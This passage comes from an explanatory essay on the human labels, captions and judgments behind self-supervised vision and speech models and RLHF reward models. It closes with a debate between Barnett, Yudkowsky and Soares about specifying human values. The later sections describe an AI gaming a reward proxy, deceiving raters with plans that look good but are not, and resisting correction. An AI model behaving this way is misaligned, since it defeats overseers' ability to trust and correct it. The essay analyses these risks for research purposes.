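The figures for ViT-22B come from a slightly different test procedure. Software assigned its labels, which are from Google's private collection, so even the label-trained network at the top did not learn from millions of individual human decisions. On the relabeled pictures, DINOv3 matches or nearly matches the caption-trained networks. It outlines objects much better, scoring 55.9 on ADE20K against 42.7 for SigLIP 2 and 38.9 for PEcore. Captions rarely describe where one object ends and another begins, so a network that learns from pixels has an advantage at this task.

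The best ImageNet results have changed little in 2026. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims a record of 89.3 percent with a linear read-out, but Siméoni and colleagues had already listed that figure for PEcore. The new network's training data include MetaCLIP, a collection of captioned images, so its result doesn't set a record for learning from images alone.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested whether any single number in DINOv2's feature list could separate one of twelve broad groups, such as cats or birds, from everything else. A number passed if a random member of the group outscored a random outsider more than 70 percent of the time. DINOv2 had a passing number for nine groups, and a label-trained network with the same architecture had one for eleven. For dogs, the best number reached 67 percent in DINOv2 and 76 percent in the other network. Labels improved the separation, but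 most of the groups could be separated without them. However, DINOv2's training pictures had been chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's, so they may have contained unusually clear examples of these groups.

### What augmentation builds in

In every method that compares views, someone has to decide how the views may differ. If the program mirrors photographs at random, the network learns that left and right don't matter. Lao points out that this is harmful for road signs, since mirroring can reverse their meaning. A label in supervised training can at least show the network that two similar pictures belong to different classes, whereas in self-supervised training the alterations themselves do much to define the task.

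Random color changes can teach a network something like the color constancy that Brooks discussed. SimCLR randomly recolors photographs and trains the network to treat the different versions as the same picture. This takes a few lines of code and no labels. But it is a crude substitute for color constancy, because a network that learns to ignore color altogether can't use the fact that stop signs are red.

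Hernandez-Garcia concludes that self-supervised methods are really supervised, because people define their tasks and data augmentation contains a lot of knowledge about human vision. He jokes that "hyper-supervised" would have been a better name. Lao argues that researchers should state their assumptions because they can't avoid making them, and he proposes a checklist for doing so. This is his answer to the objection that all learning involves human choices, so the distinction is only a matter of words.

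Augmentation supplies human knowledge as a general rule, while labeling supplies it case by case. The single decision that mirroring doesn't matter applies to a billion photographs. This is much more like convolution, which also builds in a rule about what a network should ignore, than like a million labels saying whether a photograph shows a cat. Augmentation therefore supports the idea that people's knowledge never disappeared, but not premise 4, which is about labels.

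Using random crops as views also assumes that the crops show the same thing. That is probably true of two crops of a cat portrait, but two crops of a street scene may show a bus and a tree, and the network still has to treat them as the same. Lao reports that DINO networks do worse on ImageNet when researchers add more pictures without a central object, which suggests that the method works best on pictures that have one, as the pictures people like to take often do.

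### Ten minutes of transcripts

Sound has no obvious equivalent of a random crop, and the best-known self-supervised method for speech hides part of the recording instead. Facebook's researchers published it in 2020 under the name wav2vec 2.0. Training has these steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the sound wave into a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds.
2. The program hides about half of these lists, in stretches that average 300 milliseconds, or roughly the length of a short syllable.
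3. A transformer uses the remaining sound on both sides to produce its own list for each hidden moment.
4. Another part of the network converts the original lists into codes from a limited stock, which it learns at the same time.
5. For each hidden moment, the network has to pick the true code from among 100 wrong ones taken from elsewhere in the same recording.

A network that guessed at random would be right once in 101 attempts. To do better, it has to learn which sounds tend to follow which. The wrong codes come from the same speaker and microphone, so it can't succeed just by recognizing a voice. Goyal and colleagues report 53,000 hours of training audio, about six years of continuous speech.

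The researchers then added an output layer for letters and fine-tuned the network on transcribed speech, using the same loss as Deep Speech 2. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, made up of 48 short recordings, the network had a word error rate of 4.8 percent on clean audiobook recordings and 8.2 percent on more difficult recordings. Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.33 percent on the clean recordings after training on 11,940 hours of labeled speech, more than 70,000 times as much.

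The comparison is less dramatic because the unlabeled recordings were also audiobooks, so they closely resembled the test, whereas Baidu's recordings covered many kinds of speech. The result also depends on a language model trained on the text of thousands of books. Without it, the network got around 40 percent of the words wrong. Ten minutes of transcripts were enough to teach the network roughly which letters go with which sounds, but not how to spell English. The language model supplied the spelling, which it learned from text that people had written but didn't have to match with recordings.

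### A recognizer without transcripts

The following year, Facebook's researchers removed the need for the ten minutes as well. Their system, wav2vec-U, learns from recordings and unrelated text. It first cuts each recording wherever the wav2vec 2.0 features change noticeably, which gives pieces about as long as a phoneme. A converter turns the text into phonemes. One network then assigns a phoneme to each piece of sound, while a second is trained to distinguish the resulting sequences from those from real text. The first network is trained to produce sequences that the second can't distinguish from real ones.

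People break simple ciphers in a similar way. If every letter in a message has been replaced by another, the most common symbol probably stands for "e", and the pair that stands for "th" will appear about as often as "th" does in English. With enough text, only one assignment of letters gives plausible sentences. Likewise, only a nearly correct assignment of phonemes to sounds gives sequences with the patterns of English.

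After further training on its own output, wav2vec-U had a word error rate of 5.9 percent on the difficult audiobook recordings, lower than the ten-minute system's. On TIMIT, the small benchmark of read sentences, its phoneme error rate was 11.3 percent, compared with 20.7 percent for a label-trained deep network in Hinton and colleagues' 2012 review.

The system even chose its settings without transcripts, by checking how closely its output resembled real text. But its phoneme converter relies on human knowledge of English pronunciation. Baidu's team had needed thousands of hours of transcripts to do without a pronunciation dictionary. Facebook's team avoided transcripts but needed pronunciation rules, so in this case human knowledge moved from the labels back into a hand-built component.

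### Transcripts from the web

OpenAI's researchers took the opposite approach with Whisper, released in 2022, which they trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. Most of this was weak supervision, since people had written the transcripts for viewers and listeners rather than to train a model. Other speech recognizers had produced some of the transcripts, and the team tried to remove these by looking for signs such as missing punctuation or text entirely in capitals. It also inspected the sources on which an early version of Whisper made the most errors, and removed the low-quality ones.

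The Whisper paper compares the model with a wav2vec 2.0 network fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a dataset of audiobook recordings. Both had a word error rate of 2.7 percent on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, but across a range of other test sets Whisper averaged 12.8 percent and the wav2vec 2.0 network 29.3 percent. The two networks differ in several ways, but the comparison shows that good features and a narrow set of transcripts don't guarantee a recognizer that works on other kinds of recordings. Whisper was trained on more varied transcribed recordings, which included accents, noise and ordinary conversation.

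Many languages have few transcripts on the web. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including hundreds that no recognizer had handled before. Its largest version uses a wav2vec 2.0-style network with seven billion weights, trained on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. The researchers then trained the system on transcribed speech, and paid native speakers to record and transcribe languages for which almost no data existed. The system gets fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 percent of the languages. For other languages, a user can supply a few recordings with transcripts, and the system will attempt to transcribe the rest, with lower accuracy. This greatly reduces the transcription needed for a language such as Bambara, though a person still has to transcribe the first few recordings.

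### The jobs that remain

The table shows what did each job in each system.

| System | Train the features | Fit the read-out | Select the training data | Measure the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | labels | labels | workers' votes | labels |
| SEER | images alone, then labels in fine-tuning | labels | random choice | labels |
| CLIP | captions | class names in sentences | word list, matched to captions | labels |
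| DINOv2 | images alone | labels | similarity to curated sets | labels |
| DINOv3 | images alone | labels | clustering, curated sets | labels |
| wav2vec 2.0 | sound alone, then transcripts in fine-tuning | ten minutes of transcripts | existing audiobooks | transcripts |
| wav2vec-U | sound alone | unrelated text and a phoneme converter | existing audiobooks | transcripts |
| Whisper | web transcripts | web transcripts | checks on the transcripts | transcripts |
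| Omnilingual ASR | sound alone, then transcripts | transcripts | choice of languages | transcripts |

Labels have proved largely replaceable for training features, which is where most of them were used. DINOv3 comes within about a point of the best label-trained network, and the gap is smaller on the relabeled pictures. Human judgments are useful but not essential for selecting data, since they added about two and a half points on ImageNet in both DINO experiments.

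Measurement is the only column that hasn't changed since AlexNet. Oquab and colleagues write that researchers developed most self-supervised methods with ImageNet accuracy as a "debugging signal". They used ImageNet's labels to guide ten changes to an earlier training recipe, and accuracy by the voting method rose from 74.5 to 82.0 percent. Radford and colleagues admit that they repeatedly checked CLIP against labeled validation sets, often with thousands of examples, while developing it. During DINOv3's training, the network kept improving at naming objects but got worse at outlining them. Siméoni and colleagues tracked this decline with labeled test pictures, then designed an extra loss to prevent it. In each case, researchers used labels to choose the training method but not to correct the features. This is good evidence for premise 2, and it means that a model trained without labels may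 still have been developed with them.

The read-out needs far fewer labels than it once did, but it still needs information from people. A network might put all the huskies in one cluster and all the malamutes in another. It couldn't learn from the photographs alone that English speakers call the first group "huskies", or that a competition would treat the two breeds as separate classes but put every kind of sofa in one. Names are conventions, so a system has to get them from people, whether through labels, captions or a list of classes. In principle, one name per class could be enough if the clusters matched the classes exactly, which for ImageNet would mean a thousand decisions instead of more than a million.

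Marcus was right about the systems he was describing. Networks now need far fewer labels than he had reason to expect, but more examples than ever. Radford and colleagues say that CLIP doesn't solve deep learning's poor use of data. Its training went through 400 million images 32 times, and someone who looked at one image every second would need 405 years to see as many. Hernandez-Garcia replied to Marcus that needing a lot of data is not a fatal flaw, since people also take in an enormous amount through their senses and start with what evolution has given them. If most of the data needs no labels, the main burden is computing and storage. Marcus also complained that deep learning had no way to learn a concept from a verbal definition. CLIP's use of class names was a step toward this, although it works only for things described in its training captions.

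AlexNet's designers may still have needed labels. They trained their network on two graphics processors for about six days, while SEER trained on 512 much faster ones for about eight. Speech researchers did try unlabeled recordings at the time, but in the Bing experiments of 2012 these helped far less than transcribed ones. Premise 4 is probably true of the first successes, because nobody then had a method that could get much out of unlabeled data. But recognition now requires labels mainly to name what is recognized and to test the system.

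## What the argument means for claims about general methods

A vision system that needs people mainly to name its categories and test its answers is much closer to Sutton's ideal than AlexNet was. Whether it proves him right depends on what people mean when they say that general methods need no built-in knowledge. They could mean any of the following:

- Nobody has to design the solution by hand.
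- No human knowledge of the domain has to enter at any stage.
- The objective can be short enough for people to write down.

One claim about a method's generality can be true while others are false. Suppose a hospital trains a network on a million X-rays, each labeled with a doctor's diagnosis. Nobody designs the solution by hand, but every correction during training depends on medical knowledge, and stating the full objective requires the whole database of diagnoses.

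### What vision and speech support

Vision and speech recognition strongly support the claim that nobody has to design the solution. AlexNet learned its own features and beat systems with hand-built ones on the same labels, and Deep Speech 2 needed no phonemes or pronunciation dictionary. But people still designed the architectures, and Sutton now gives such work more credit than his essay did. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that training makes a network solve the problems it has seen, but that nothing in training makes it do well on new ones. When a network does generalize well, he said, "the researchers did it", by trying different designs until one worked. This is probably too strong, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiments even a plain network without convolution did far better than chance on new photographs, although other designs did better.

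Hand design can also be useful where it isn't necessary. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* gives the example of Stockfish, the leading chess program since 2020. Its engineers replaced their hand-written method of judging positions with a small neural network but kept their own efficient search. Stockfish then overtook Leela, which used a network hundreds of times larger and had learned chess from little more than the rules.

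Existing systems contradict the claim that general methods need no human knowledge. Even wav2vec-U, which was trained without transcripts, used rules of English pronunciation, and vision systems still need people to supply category names.

AlexNet's training objective was short only if the labels don't count as part of it. The formula for the average loss takes about thirty characters to write, but the same formula would also train a network to find tumors or memorize random labels, so it contains nothing about cats. The formula can be this short because it refers to the labels, which a computer needs to evaluate it. Those labels record more than a million human judgments and hold up to 1.6 megabytes of information.

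People specified the same task to CLIP with only a thousand class names, which at roughly ten letters each come to 10 kilobytes, less than a hundredth of the limit for the labels. The names were enough because CLIP had already learned from 400 million captions what English words refer to. An objective can therefore be short if the system already knows a lot about how people describe the world. It remains an open question whether a system without that knowledge could learn to recognize objects from a short objective.

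| Claim | Go, learned from self-play | AlexNet on ImageNet | CLIP on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to design the solution | mostly true | true of the features | true of the features |
| No human knowledge has to enter | true apart from the rules | false, because of the labels | false, because of the captions |
| The objective can be short | true | false if the labels count | true once it has learned from captions |

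Vision and speech may also be unusually favorable cases. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that all of Sutton's examples have objectives that are easy to quantify, since people can easily match speech to text and annotate most pictures. Most organizations, by contrast, struggle to define what they want. Bailey made a similar point in 2019. Researchers can measure directly whether a system recognizes words, but in other fields a system can do well on the measure and miss the goal. Bailey's example is a pair of Facebook programs that learned to negotiate over how to divide some items. The researchers wanted the programs to use coherent English, but the measure rewarded good deals, and the programs got them without it. The successes in vision and speech are therefore weak evidence about fields where people cannot easily supply a standard.

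### Sutton and Silver on learning from experience

Sutton no longer relies on human data to make his case. He told Patel that language models are in some ways "a classic case of the bitter lesson", meaning that they resemble the methods that lose out in his essay. Adding more human knowledge improves them, which feels good, but he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually. His view is awkward for the many people who cite the success of language models as proof of his essay.

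Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that they could in principle, but that in practice this has always turned out badly because researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. He admitted that this explanation was speculative. He also said that the bitter lesson is an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

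Sutton uses "experience" to mean a continuing stream of actions, sensations and rewards. If a robot predicts that a cup will fall when released, it finds out within a second whether it was right, and no person has to label the event. Sutton holds that a system learns most of what it knows about the world from predictions like this, and that the reward is a small but crucial part of the data. He argues that animals never learn from examples of correct behavior, and that formal schooling is an exception that nobody should base a theory on. Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which has so many steps that people have to learn it by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such learning a small addition to trial and error.

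David Silver, who led the development of Google DeepMind's Go programs, holds a similar view. According to Physics World, he argues that giving a system what people already know doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. In a 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton divided recent AI into eras of simulation, human data and experience. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* reports that they date the era of experience from AlphaProof, a 2024 system that learned to prove theorems by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

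AlphaProof started from human work, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge. It first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated about 100 million more, which a checker scored without human judgment. This is strong evidence that human examples can become a small part of the training data, at least in fields where results can be checked automatically.

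Most fields have no proof checker, so the reward has to come from somewhere else. When Patel asked what it should be, Sutton said that "the reward function is arbitrary". In chess it is winning, for a squirrel it might involve nuts, and for animals in general it is pleasure and the avoidance of pain. He would also reward a system for understanding its environment better. A robot rewarded this way could learn a great deal about a cat by walking around it, but not that breeders call the cat Burmese.

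Silver and Sutton suggest building rewards from measurements of the world. If a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness, the reward might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. Instruments record these, so nobody has to label each day as good or bad. But someone has to choose the measurements and decide how much each one counts, and an assistant could improve all three while its user ignored a painful knee. Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback adjust the reward, which again requires human judgment, though much less than labeling does. With learning from experience, people therefore have to tell a system less about the world, but the system depends more on a brief and accurate statement of what they want.

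Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces a company the two men founded to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They call synthetic data, which models generate to train other models, "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator and a system has to keep correcting its picture of the world. Sutton also estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

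### Whose knowledge counts

Rogers thinks the analogy with games misled people. A program can generate as many games of chess as it needs, choose which positions to learn from, and rely on the result of every game. But people have to write text before a model can learn from it, developers have to use whatever exists, and the quality of a text depends on why its author wrote it. She therefore distinguishes two readings of the bitter lesson. On the soft reading, methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation. On the hard reading, scale is all anyone needs. Language models seem to support both readings, but only if one ignores the knowledge in the text they learn from.

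Rogers argues that more text doesn't remove this dependence on people. A few patterns of language are very common and many more are rare, so almost any large sample covers the common ones but misses rare ones, and developers can't tell which. The world also keeps changing, so a model needs new contributions from people. Rogers concludes that dependence on people is unavoidable when human knowledge is a large part of what the system has to model, and that researchers should find ways to credit and reward the people who supply it. She is wary of letting systems learn from experience instead, because a company that trained its customer service chatbot this way would make its customers bear the consequences of the chatbot's mistakes.

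The argument's conclusion is convincing for language and names. It applies much less to mathematics, where a program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, or to how a falling cup behaves. In vision, ImageNet's labels contain people's knowledge of cats and dogs but no theory of how people see, so whether AlexNet followed the bitter lesson depends on whose knowledge the lesson excludes.

Some defenders of language models accept that the models rely on human knowledge and see this as their great advantage. *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, an essay published by the non-profit OpenMined, argues that a system that learned everything from scratch would have to repeat the work of evolution. The essay estimates that evolution needed perhaps 10⁵⁰ operations, compared with about 10²⁶ for training a current model. On those figures, learning from human text takes 10²⁴ times fewer operations.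 The estimate for evolution is extremely rough, and it assumes that a machine would have to search as wastefully as evolution did. Programs that learned Go from scratch surpassed human knowledge of the game within days.

OpenMined's essay also denies that human data is running out. It puts the training data of leading models at 100 to 200 terabytes and all digitized data at 180 zettabytes, about a billion times as much. Much of the digitized data is presumably video, backups and duplicates, but hospitals and companies hold valuable records that no public model has used.

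On this view, collecting human data on a large scale is itself the general method. ImageNet's builders could make the same case, since they used one procedure for more than 20,000 categories and did not have to redesign it when the subject changed from dogs to trucks. But Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation, and human judgment does not get cheaper in the same way. A developer who wants ten times as many expert answers needs roughly ten times as much of the experts' time. Text that people have already written for other reasons takes no more of their time, but developers can use it up, which is why Sutton asked whether language models will reach the limits of their data.

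### Preferences and rubrics in language models

A language model gains most of its knowledge by predicting text that nobody labeled for the purpose. Developers then have to make it give useful answers, and for this they still rely on human labeling, as with ImageNet.

One common method relies on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score *r*. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is taken to be

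P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 0.62. If the person did choose A, the loss is −ln(0.62), or about 0.47. A correction that widens the gap between the scores from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the probability to 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.31. Once trained, the reward model scores new answers while the language model learns to produce higher-scoring ones.

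The amount of human input can be small. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking nine answers conveys at most log₂(9!), or 18.5 bits, so the rankings hold at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, a twentieth of the limit for ImageNet's labels. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post about AI and human values, Stephen McAleese points out that so few judgments can be enough because the reward model starts as a copy of a language model. Like CLIP, such a model has already learned a lot about people, so people can specify the task briefly.

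A reward model is a verifier in the sense that it can score an answer nobody has seen, whereas ImageNet's labels cover only the photographs in the dataset. But it scores answers by predicting what a labeler would prefer, so its scores are only as good as the labelers' judgment and the network's ability to generalize from it.

A rubric lists the labeler's reasons, which comparisons leave unstated. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language, and subtract 6 for naming a dangerous dose of a drug. An answer that advises calling an ambulance in plain language but names a dangerous dose scores 10 + 4 − 6 = 8 points out of 20, for a reward of 0.4. Without the mistake, the reward would be 0.7. Another language model usually checks which criteria the answer meets.

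HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, has 48,562 such criteria from 262 physicians. That year, researchers at Scale AI used rubrics as rewards to train models on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote many of those rubrics, guided by reference answers, so the human contribution was partly indirect.

Hand-specification is easier to see in a rubric than in an ImageNet label. A worker could accept a picture of a cat without explaining why, while a doctor who writes a rubric has to state what makes an answer good, usually again for each new question. But one rubric can score any number of attempts at its question, so it produces far more training signal than a single label. Rogers cites Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, for the view that this kind of reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than the earlier training on text. Programming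 and mathematics are partial exceptions, because tests and proof checkers can score many answers without a rubric.

### From recognition to alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Computers learned to recognize cats through general methods, without anyone writing down a theory of vision, so perhaps they can also learn to behave well without anyone writing down a theory of ethics. In the most optimistic version of this analogy, people would state a simple objective, and powerful search and learning would work out how to achieve it.

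The labeling argument exposes a gap in the analogy between recognition and alignment. ImageNet's objective looked simple because it relied on human judgments, which contained nearly everything specific about the task. Anyone who expects a simple objective to work for alignment has to explain what it would rely on and whether that source would be good enough. The argument shows only that the success of general methods at recognition doesn't make alignment's objective easy to specify, not that alignment is impossible.

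Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long argued that the objective is complicated. In his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center. A machine that grants exactly this wish might throw her out of the building. The wisher also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things he didn't think to mention. Yudkowsky wrote that a finite message could describe all the judgments a person would make, because a brain is finite, but that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small".

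MIRI itself compared learning human values to image recognition. In a passage from its technical agenda, quoted by Barnett (2023) in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, MIRI wrote that it is implausibly difficult to program a rule for identifying cats, but possible to build a system that learns to identify them. It suggested that a system could similarly learn human values from training data. Both sides of the later debate therefore agreed that nobody should try to write the values down directly.

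### Pointing to human judgments

On the hopeful view, pointing to judgments is a workable way to specify something. ImageNet's builders never defined a cat, but networks trained on its labels learned to recognize cats despite the labeling mistakes.

Barnett argued that GPT-4 had brought something similar within reach for values. He was writing about what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as a person would. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant, even when their words could be taken literally to allow something else. Barnett predicted that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and treat its answers as an adequate "human value function". In his view, the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn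 values, because people cannot program them by hand.

He claimed that an explicit function people can consult is more useful than understanding hidden inside a machine, and that MIRI had expected such a function to be hard to obtain. He explicitly did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them. Looking back a year later, he wrote that language models rarely follow instructions as literally and destructively as the machines in the old thought experiments.

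One commenter summarized Barnett's position as a very short program that queries GPT about what is good, and Barnett agreed that this was reasonably accurate. The program can be short for the same reason that CLIP needs only class names, which is that the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* makes a related prediction that larger language models will understand human morals in great detail and, without further training, be about as well or badly aligned as people are. That would not be very reassuring for a system with much more power than any person.

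The success of image recognition also counts against the idea that a small error in specifying values must ruin everything. The researcher Katja Grace points out that networks learn complicated concepts such as the human face very accurately, even though nobody could have written an exact description of a face. If values can be learned in the same way, the learned version could be good enough.

### Where the judgments run out

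Yudkowsky criticized a plan of this kind in *Magical Categories*. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and that designers build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligent machine with that motive might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

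Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* accuses Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth, and of confusing reinforcement learning in general with one simple kind of network. Modern networks can tell a drawing from a face, and people could correct one that couldn't by adding correctly labeled drawings to its training set. Like an engineer's fix for the taped stop sign, this works only for mistakes that somebody has noticed. *Are Magical Categories Relatively Simple?* identifies the deeper difficulty. People find "smile" a simple category because they already think in terms of people and happiness, but for a learning program, the simplest rule that fits the same examples may be different.

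A comment on Barnett's post explains why a knowledgeable model doesn't automatically solve this. Suppose that two goals fit all the training judgments, "do what people value" and "do what the raters will approve of". Each might take a million bits to describe to a program that knew nothing about people, but only 12 bits and 9 bits, respectively, for a model that has learned from human text. If each additional bit halves the chance that training settles on a goal, the model is still eight times as likely to end up with the wrong one. The odds depend on the difference between the two lengths, and greater knowledge can shorten both without helping the better goal. These figures are made up, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but the argument doesn't depend on values being hard to understand.

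Yudkowsky made a related distinction in his reply to Barnett. He had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments easily, including which answers people would approve of. He said the hard part was making it prefer what people value, and that the complexity of value makes this harder because there is more to get right. Image recognition provides almost no evidence on this point. A classifier's task is to give an answer, so researchers can test whether it recognizes cats but have little reason to ask about its preferences. Preferences matter for an agent that acts in the world, because it can know exactly what people want and still do something else.

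In the same discussion, a commenter ridiculed the short program that consults GPT by comparing it to an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That instruction would be just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Another commenter replied that a stranger would be slow and lack the context, whereas a language model inside the system could follow the system's reasoning as it happened. That is an advantage, but it doesn't help if the model's judgments are wrong about the cases that matter.

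At least one of Barnett's critics accepted pointing. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that some form of indirection, in which a system refers to human judgment instead of a written list of values, is probably the right way to specify values. He was concerned about which judgments to use. An AI could construct a case that looks good to people but isn't, to test whether its goal was what they value or what they approve of. People would approve of the case, and training on their approval would then reward the deception. Soares also thought that small errors in a model of human judgment could grow large as a system reasoned its way to conclusions that no person had considered.

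Search makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but gets a higher score from the reward model than any good answer. If a system picks an answer at random, the chance of a bad one is 0.1 percent. If it generates a thousand answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, even though the reward model seems 99.9 percent reliable on ordinary answers. The ImageNet networks classified photographs that other people had taken, so search did not magnify their errors in this way.

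People can sometimes correct labeling mistakes by looking again or asking an expert, as researchers did with ImageNet's labels. But there may be no expert to ask about a plan whose effects will take twenty years to appear, or a program too long for anyone to read. If people judge such plans and programs by how convincing they look, their judgments will share the same error, and collecting more of them will not average it out.

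Another dispute in the comments concerned values that people rarely hold. In what appears to be a later reply, Yudkowsky argued that corrigibility (letting people correct a system or switch it off) and "low impact" (avoiding large side effects) are absent from the training data because they are not part of ordinary human life. Others answered that people write about these values, so a language model can learn what they mean. Both could be right, since a model can learn what corrigibility means from an essay without seeing many examples of anyone practicing it.

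Vojta Kovařík, another commenter, thought that language models already cared about people's preferences to some extent, and that the main question was whether this would survive stronger optimization and unfamiliar situations. He said he would be more optimistic if developers built a language model that users could not trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters to catch bad requests and answers.
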